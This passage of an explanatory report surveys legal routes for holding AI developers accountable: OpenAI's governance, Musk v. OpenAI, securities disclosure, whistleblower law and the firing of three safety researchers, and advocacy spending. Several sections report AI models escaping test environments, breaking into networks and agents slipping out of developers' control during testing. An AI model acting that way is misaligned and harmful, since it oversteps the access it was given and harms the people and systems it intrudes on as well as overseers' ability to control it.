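Only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are not also on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second such director. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business.

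The nonprofit's financial stake could also influence its decisions. In the restructuring it received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution. The campaigners still considered the outcome much better than the original plan, under which the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business.

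Not For Private Gain (2026) warned in a September review that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access it needs to oversee the company. The *Report Card* claims that the agreement requires OpenAI to staff the safety committee properly. The California text contains no such requirement, so an attorney general who wanted one would have to negotiate it. A good time to negotiate would be before OpenAI sells shares to the public, when it will want to avoid a dispute with a regulator. According to the Economic Security Project, EyesOnOpenAI has already asked Bonta to check OpenAI's compliance and value the nonprofit's assets before the share sale.

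Bonta has not relied on charity law so far. His November 2026 suit over OpenAI's testing names the nonprofit as well as the company, but the cover of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites only unfair competition and nuisance law. Neither requires the state to prove that directors were disloyal to the mission.

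### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued as a donor to enforce its purpose. He accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of using the money to build a for-profit business that abandoned the original mission. His claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

A jury in Oakland rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI on 18 May 2026. It found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI had launched its commercial subsidiary in 2019, and Musk first sued in 2024. The jury's role was only advisory, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder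 (2026).

His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". That is correct, so the verdict neither clears OpenAI nor shows that a donor could win such a case. It does show that donors have to act quickly when a charity changes direction. California's attorney general has ten years to bring a charitable trust claim, so the state could still sue over conduct that a donor is too late to challenge.

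### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic has no parent charity, but both it and OpenAI's business are Delaware public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance those interests against those of people the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares.

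The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets. Suppose a board could spend three more months testing a model, at a cost of $5 billion in lost sales. Either delaying the release or going ahead would be lawful if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a reasonable person could defend. This corporate form protects directors who choose caution but rarely forces them to choose it. OpenAI's charter is stricter because it requires directors to ignore profit on safety questions.

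Under Delaware law, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of a company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. When OpenAI restructured, 2% of it was worth about $10 billion at the valuation implied by the nonprofit's stake. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's listing therefore made it far easier for a group of safety-minded investors to qualify, though they would still face the lenient legal standard.

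People outside the company can't sue over the balance. Under Delaware law, directors owe them no duty merely because the company affects them or because they care about its public purpose. A business hacked by Anthropic's models would have to sue for its own losses instead. Letting outsiders enforce the duty would allow nearly anyone to challenge nearly any decision by an AI company, but barring them leaves the intended beneficiaries dependent on shareholders, who may prefer profits.

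Anthropic has tried to address this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect most of its directors. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

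Such arrangements have a poor record. The law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter examine them in a paper on what they call "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker whose independent board fought with its owner. Fortune (2026) reports that of the three companies known to have given a mission's guardians power over investors, one ended in failure and another has already had a crisis. The crisis was at OpenAI, whose board used its legal power to fire Altman in November 2023 but took him back four days later under pressure from employees and investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026).

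### Misleading investors about safety

Anthropic became subject to the disclosure rules for public companies when it listed on 19 November 2026. It must publish regular financial reports and describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them.

The strictest rule applies to the documents used to sell new shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can recover losses caused by a false or misleading statement of an important fact, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so the banks have a reason to question safety claims before the sale.

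For later statements, such as annual reports and interviews, investors must show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it. They must usually present specific evidence of this before they can demand internal documents. This rule also covers private companies that sell shares, so it already applies to what OpenAI tells its investors.

Suppose a developer says in its prospectus that it tests its most capable models in environments isolated from the internet. Six months before the offering, a test environment was online by mistake, and a model broke into a hospital's network. Managers knew about the break-in but didn't disclose it. An investor buys 1,000 shares at the offering price of $100. When a newspaper reveals the incident, the price falls to $90 and stays there.

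| What the investor must show | In this example |
|---|---|
| Bought shares issued in the offering | Yes. Someone who bought later on the stock market might be unable to prove which shares they got. |
| The statement was false or misleading at the time of the offering | Probably. The claim is specific, and the company knew of an exception. A first escape after the offering would not make the claim false when investors relied on the prospectus. |
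| A reasonable investor would have considered it important | Likely, if the incident threatened lawsuits, new regulation or a pause in training. The company would argue that a single contained mistake was trivial. |
| The company intended to mislead | Not required for a claim over the prospectus. |
| A loss | $10 a share, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. |

If the company proved that $4 of the fall came from a general drop in technology shares, the investor would recover $6,000. If investors still held all 50 million shares from the offering, the company would owe them $300 million. The hospital would get nothing from this case, and the court would not order the developer to improve its tests.

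Anthropic doesn't fit the example, because it publicly disclosed its models' break-ins before filing its prospectus in October. California's suit makes a similar allegation about OpenAI's assurances of secure testing, though under other laws. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If OpenAI lists its shares, its prospectus will have to be consistent with that history.

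### Tips and shareholder proposals

Anyone can send evidence of a misleading statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can demand documents, sue and impose penalties. Unlike an investor, the SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. It pays tipsters 10% to 30% of what it collects if their original information leads to sanctions above $1 million, and federal rules limit companies' power to stop people from reporting to it. But the SEC has no duty to act on a tip. Ten state attorneys general have asked it to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI goes public, according to the *Report Card*, but their request concerns conflicts of interest, not the safety of OpenAI's models.

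Shareholders can also ask for a vote on a proposal, such as a request for an independent report on how a developer isolates dangerous models. Under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, an investor with $25,000 in shares must have held them for at least a year, and one with $2,000 for at least three years. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing therefore couldn't qualify until November 2027. In October 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, questioned whether Delaware law gives shareholders any right to make non-binding proposals, so this route may narrow.

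Most shareholder proposals are only advisory, and companies can often exclude those about ordinary business decisions. At Anthropic, the founders could defeat a proposal even if every other shareholder supported it. A proposal that fails can still embarrass managers if large investment funds vote for it. In 2024, a union federation's proposal that Apple report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote, which is hard to dismiss as the view of a few activists.

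### When the company admits the danger

A developer can avoid most securities claims by disclosing its risks. Anthropic's registration statement has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning of "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. An investor who bought shares after that warning can't easily claim to have been misled about the danger.

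A warning has to be accurate, though. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned of possible security problems without revealing that it had already found one in its Google+ social network. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer might be liable if it warns that its models "could" escape from a test when it knows that one already has.

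Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The criticism is fair, but a vague or mild description of an uncertain risk is hard to prove false. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing has little about risks to people other than investors, and that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. Large developers' transparency reports under SB 53 partly serve that purpose, because they cover catastrophic risks whether or not they would affect the share price.

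## What protects an employee who reports a danger?

California law gives some protection to an employee who warns officials or a manager about a frontier model, depending on the employee's job, what they report and whom they tell. Federal law protects reports on certain subjects, such as securities fraud, but Congress has passed no whistleblower law for AI. None of these laws clearly protects an employee who talks to an outside evaluator. One of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 says he was fired for doing so.

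### Why the other routes need insiders

Outsiders can read what a developer publishes and try what it releases, but they can't tell whether a model escaped from a test last month or whether a manager ignored a warning about it. State incident rules rely on developers to report themselves. The FTC needs internal records to show that a safety claim was false, and a plaintiff alleging negligence has to show what the company could have foreseen. Subpoenas can produce these records, but someone first needs a reason to send one and some idea of what to ask for.

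Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a letter from House Democrats described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August. An attorney general trying to prove that OpenAI knew about the danger would want those two employees as witnesses.

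Insiders can also influence legislation. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been negotiating an AI safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher resigned, according to sources LaCasse cites in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

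### What SB 53 offers safety staff

The employee provisions of California's SB 53 apply to all frontier developers, including those too small to be subject to its main disclosure duties. They protect a "covered employee", defined in AGORA's copy of the text as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can also report that the developer has violated SB 53, for example by ignoring its own safety framework. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they don't have to be right.

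The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list excludes journalists, outside evaluators, and the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives developers' own incident reports.

A developer may not punish an employee for a protected report, or use a contract or policy to prevent one. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, either with workplace notices or in writing every year. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The company may still be able to identify an anonymous employee if only a few people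 knew about the test they reported.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. That is a higher standard than in most civil cases, so a developer with a plausible but poorly documented reason could lose.

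The employee can also get a temporary order by showing reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from using their rights, and the order stays in force during any appeal. An employee who wins may recover legal fees. However, the attorney general cannot seek civil penalties for retaliation under SB 53, so enforcement falls largely to the employee, who may no longer have a salary.

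### Did late amendments leave most staff out?

Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. According to a California Legislature analysis, the Assembly amended the bill on 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned then that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

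The wording mostly supports Winshell on eligibility. SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the relevant risks. SB 53's definition excludes contractors and any employee whose job doesn't involve critical safety incidents, which is probably most of the staff at a large developer. For example, an engineer who works on making a chatbot faster might find logs showing that agents have left a test environment. The special protections wouldn't cover this engineer, who may have the best evidence in the company but isn't responsible for that risk.

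The boundary is uncertain, because someone who maintains the test environment could argue that this work counts as "managing" the risk. No court appears to have interpreted the phrase.

But "illusion" is too strong. Staff who qualify get a favourable burden of proof and quick access to a judge, and SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' rights under California's general whistleblower law. Even Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights.

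Sayidali and colleagues make a separate criticism, that SB 53 protects safety warnings only if the danger meets its high threshold for catastrophic risk. This is correct for reports of danger, but an employee who reports a violation of SB 53 doesn't have to show a danger on that scale.

### The general laws

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in any job. They can report to any government agency, to a manager or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The burden of proof works as it does under SB 53. Since 2024, the law has presumed retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, although the employer can rebut that presumption.

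The main limitation of Section 1102.5 is that the employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken a law or regulation. It does not protect someone who thinks a lawful training run could end in disaster. It also exempts employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, an exception developers would probably use. SB 53's employee provisions contain no such exception. Federal trade secrets law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation.

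New York's general whistleblower law is broader, covering reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

A federal securities rule, Rule 21F-17, limits what companies can put in their agreements with staff. It bars anyone from impeding a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies too. In 2023 one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. In 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, but no enforcement action appears to have followed.

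A safety researcher can use this rule only if their report concerns something linked to investors, such as the company telling investors that its test environments are isolated when the researcher knows they are connected to the internet. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has also protected its employees when they report suspected shareholder fraud, whether to a supervisor or to officials.

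### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and could report it inside the company or to the government. Employers could not use agreements signed in advance to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration.

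Federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, so courts have experience separating a specific danger from a general complaint. That experience should help address a concern developers might have, that any employee who disagreed with a launch could claim protection. Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill the strongest proposal so far but argue that it still leaves gaps.

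In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Senate does not appear to have adopted the whistleblower amendment, and S. 1792 had not become law by early December.

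### Why did OpenAI fire three safety researchers?

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear policy violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October it defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust" and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It has not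 published the details.

Constantin reports that OpenAI dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones. It reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. OpenAI also had recent reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

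The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a letter published on 8 October, they also denied leaking to the press concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They fear that the company will use their dismissals to justify giving METR and other auditors less access.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni, who worked with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to their letter, he removed sensitive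 details from material before sharing it.

These accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI could have had a real rule about handling information, and the researchers could have broken it while doing work they thought was authorised. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI would have fired people for the same conduct if they had no history of raising concerns.

### Would the law protect talking to METR?

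| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
| California's general law | Any employee | A suspected violation of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
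| SEC rule on agreements | Anyone | A possible securities violation | The SEC |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Employees; contractors too in the defence bill version | A substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law | Government officials, Congress, people inside the company |

Neither METR nor Greenblatt is part of the government or OpenAI's management, so none of these laws would clearly protect a researcher who talked to them. SB 53 might have protected a researcher who sent the same information to California's attorney general.

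Lawmakers have a reason to limit the list, because developers give evaluators access on agreed terms and would share less if any employee could go beyond those terms with legal immunity. But evaluators can't do their work well if the staff they interview are afraid of losing their jobs. A legislature could resolve much of this conflict by protecting truthful answers to an evaluator the developer has hired, as long as the evaluator keeps them confidential. The issue will become more pressing when Illinois starts requiring annual audits in 2028.

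The researchers would therefore have a stronger claim based on what they told people inside OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni probably count as covered employees under SB 53, since their work concerned models escaping control. California's decision that the Hugging Face intrusion wasn't reportable shouldn't change this, because the definition depends on an employee's responsibility for the risk of such incidents. Wang's status would depend more on her duties.

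Each fired employee would need evidence of a protected report made before the dismissal, such as an email telling a manager that OpenAI was departing from its safety framework. The October letter came too late to have caused the firings. They would also have to link the report to the dismissal. Korbak's account of his dismissal meeting helps show that OpenAI was thinking about METR, but not that it was thinking about an earlier internal warning. California's general law is another possibility because it also bars retaliation against someone the employer believes may go to the government.

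If the researchers got that far, OpenAI would need more than its brief public explanation. It would have to show which rules they broke, that they knew the rules, and ideally that it had fired other people for similar breaches. IT records could show whether Wang had asked to lose access to the email account. The disappearing messages could leave OpenAI unable to prove what the researchers shared, and the researchers unable to prove that they shared nothing confidential.

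None of the three appears to have filed a legal claim by early December 2026. They still have time to do so, because California employees generally have a year to file a retaliation complaint with the state's Labor Commissioner and often have longer to sue. If their contracts require arbitration, a claim could also proceed privately.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and requested answers by 13 November. As members of the minority, they had no power to compel a reply.

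## Which organisations pursue these routes, and what has worked?

Groups that campaign for AI safety have had their clearest successes in state legislatures. They helped pass the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, after a governor vetoed a more ambitious bill. They also helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws in 2025. It is harder to tell what their election spending achieved in 2026, because most of the results followed a national swing to the Democrats.

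### Who does what

In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which means proposing the idea or text to a legislator and then organising support. SB 53 had three sponsors: the Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, and Encode, which began as a student movement. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) describes the signing as the end of a multi-year campaign.

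| Organisation | Main work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | State and federal bills | Campaigned for Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026 |
| Secure AI Project | State bills | Co-sponsored SB 53 in 2025 |
| Economic Security California Action | State bills | Co-sponsored SB 53 in 2025 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Lobbying Congress | Pressed for changes to the FRONTIER Act in 2026 |
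| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying Congress and states | Co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024 |
| Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) | Legal research | Analyses how far federal law can displace state AI laws |
| Public Citizen | Lawsuits, research on campaign money | Sued five developers in November 2026 |
| Tech Justice Law Project | Lawsuits for injured users and families | Filed four more suits against OpenAI in October 2026 |
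| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Litigation and legal campaigns | Helped run the 2025 campaign over OpenAI's restructuring |
| The Midas Project | Watchdog | Accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 |
| PauseAI US | Protest | Holds demonstrations for an international halt |

Under SB 53, California's disclosure law, a watchdog can complain of a legal violation, rather than only a broken promise, when a developer doesn't follow its published framework. The Midas Project filed such a complaint against OpenAI, alleging that the safeguards on a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, didn't match the company's framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and California does not appear to have acted on the complaint.

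The groups' own accounts of their influence warrant some caution. Encode credits one of its directors with leading the defeat of federal preemption. But 260 state lawmakers, from every state, signed a letter against the proposed moratorium, according to Encode's *New open letter raises the pressure on OpenAI to answer key questions*, and many Republican officials also opposed it. A group's influence is easier to credit when few others were working on the same provision. Encode says it led the coalition behind a section of the annual defence act for 2025 on AI in nuclear weapons systems, a rare example of AI safety advocates getting something through Congress.

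### Charities, lobbying groups and super PACs

Because of tax law, many of these groups come in pairs, such as the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund. The Center is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so its donors can deduct their gifts. In return, it may not support or oppose candidates and may do only limited lobbying.

Most charities can choose to use a formula to calculate that limit. They may spend 20% of their first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, for a total of up to $1 million a year. A charity with a $3 million budget could spend $300,000. Charities can use no more than a quarter of their allowance to urge the public to contact legislators.

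Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, including ballot measures. Suing a developer, petitioning the FTC or urging an attorney general to investigate isn't lobbying, and neither is balanced research, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill. A charity can therefore spend its whole budget on most of the routes that don't need a new statute.

A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit for its cause. It can also spend money on elections, as long as that isn't its main activity. It usually doesn't have to name its donors publicly, but they get no charitable deduction. A wealthy donor might save about $350,000 in federal tax by giving $1 million to a charity, but would save nothing by giving it to the charity's 501(c)(4) lobbying arm.

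A super PAC can raise unlimited amounts, including from companies, and spend unlimited amounts on elections. It can't give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them, and it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

That last rule provides limited information because the reported donor can be another organisation. The Public First network, which wants stronger AI rules, has a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action and separate super PACs for each party. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million in one quarter of 2026 to a super PAC backing a New York candidate. An anonymous online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, lists $30 million that Public First Action received from undisclosed sources.

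Its largest known donor is Anthropic, which has given it $40 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved in AI politics. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. The restriction has limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's lobbying, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on campaigns.

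The industry side has a similar transparency problem. Leading the Future, the largest network opposed to strict AI rules, moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges this broke the FEC's disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### How three state campaigns went

Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California sponsored SB 1047, according to the California Senate page of its author, Scott Wiener. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, as did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

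The version of the bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered in April created a new state body to oversee large models. By August, Wiener had dropped that body, removed perjury charges for false safety statements and restricted civil penalties where no harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chambers passed the bill, by 48 to 16 and 30 to 9, but the concessions did not win over the other large developers, and Newsom vetoed it.

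Newsom then appointed a working group of academics and industry experts, and Wiener built SB 53 on its recommendations. This made the bill hard for the governor to reject, since it followed advice he had asked for. The Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to none. Anthropic endorsed the bill but said it would prefer a federal law. OpenAI lobbied against the bill, but the leading laboratories did not publicly oppose it, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

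Supporters had to accept a much weaker bill. Wiener left out SB 1047's liability for harm caused by models, as *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* notes. Amendments in September 2025 then cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and overrode local rules, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill did keep SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. CalCompute cost developers nothing and gave groups interested in economic fairness a reason to stay in the coalition.

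New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, just before adjourning, according to TCAI's *AI Legislative Update* (2025). Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the act. Encode campaigned for it, while technology trade groups and investors campaigned against it. That November, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the act was the better model because it required a company's safety measures to be reasonable, which SB 53 does not.

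Governor Hochul removed that advantage the following month. New York governors often agree to sign a bill only if legislators promise to amend it in the next session, so a sponsor must either accept the changes or face a likely veto. Bores and Gounardes lost the ban on dangerous releases, and the maximum penalties fell by 90%, but they kept the 72-hour reporting deadline and gained the new state office.

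The governor was a bigger obstacle than the legislature in both states. Advocates who want a stronger law should find out what the governor will sign before they make concessions to opponents in the legislature. The campaigns also suggest that a weak law can make a stronger one easier to pass. Illinois copied much of the text that California and New York had settled on, then added the independent audits that both had dropped. But none of the three states has yet strengthened their shared definition of a reportable incident, which did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

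### Did the election money work?

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). The network wants light regulation and one national standard. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that it supports candidates who understand the need for such a standard.

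The super PACs that want tighter rules nevertheless spent more. Gage counts $44.4 million from them and $27.9 million from industry-backed super PACs. The $44.4 million covers both Public First's network and populist groups such as Guardrails Alliance, whose supporters include technology workers and teachers' unions. Sataua cites a different tracker, which puts the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats.

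| Race | Industry-backed spending | Safety-minded spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | No major spending reported | Annie Andrews (Democrat) won |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (Democrat) won |
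| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | No major spending reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) won |

The figures for North Carolina and Colorado come from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

The New York primary in June was the most direct test, because Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author. He lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation. Bores told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". His defeat could still discourage other legislators from writing AI laws, since he faced $8 million in attacks after co-writing one. They can take some reassurance from Wiener, who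 wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's support.

In the general election, party predicted the results better than AI money did. Democrats won all four November races in the table, whichever side had paid for their advertising. Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts won in Nebraska. Gage notes that all 10 candidates targeted by two populist groups lost, but warns that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The national swing doesn't explain one defeat, that of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles.

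Money may matter more in a close primary, where voters can't rely on party labels. Public First spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who was ahead by just over 1,000 votes after the March primary, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026).

Win rates are a poor way to judge any of these groups. Most of the roughly $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election went to safe seats. White argues that crypto and AI groups give small amounts to near-certain winners partly to buy loyalty and partly to improve their records. That loyalty could help the groups when a preemption clause comes up for a vote, even if the money did not change any election result. Leading the Future ended with just over $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

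The industry's larger problem is that its support has become a liability for candidates. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two subjects, and voters angry about electricity prices don't necessarily want safety frameworks for frontier models.

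### Going directly to voters

Some states allow ballot initiatives, in which citizens propose a law by petition and put it to a public vote without the legislature's consent. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only California offers a practical version. New York has no statewide initiative, and Illinois allows one only for narrow changes to the part of its constitution that governs the legislature.

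Supporters of an ordinary California initiative needed about 547,000 valid signatures to reach the 2026 ballot, which usually means paying people to collect them. A majority of voters can then enact it, and the governor can't veto it the way he vetoed SB 1047.

An initiative can also succeed without a vote. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart qualified a privacy measure for the California ballot, then withdrew it when legislators passed a privacy law in its place. Two years later voters approved a second measure of his, which strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it. Advocates for AI safety could also use the threat of a ballot measure to put pressure on a reluctant governor.

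Ballot initiatives have risks. Legislators can't amend a California initiative without voters' approval unless its text allows it, so a poorly chosen computing threshold could stay in force for years. Developers can also spend without limit against a measure, or write their own. Uber, Lyft and other gig companies spent about $200 million on the 2020 initiative that let them keep treating drivers as contractors.

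No statewide initiative on frontier AI safety appears to have reached voters in 2026. The nearest attempt was a Californian measure on children and chatbots, which OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media created in January by merging their competing proposals. It does not appear to have made the November ballot.

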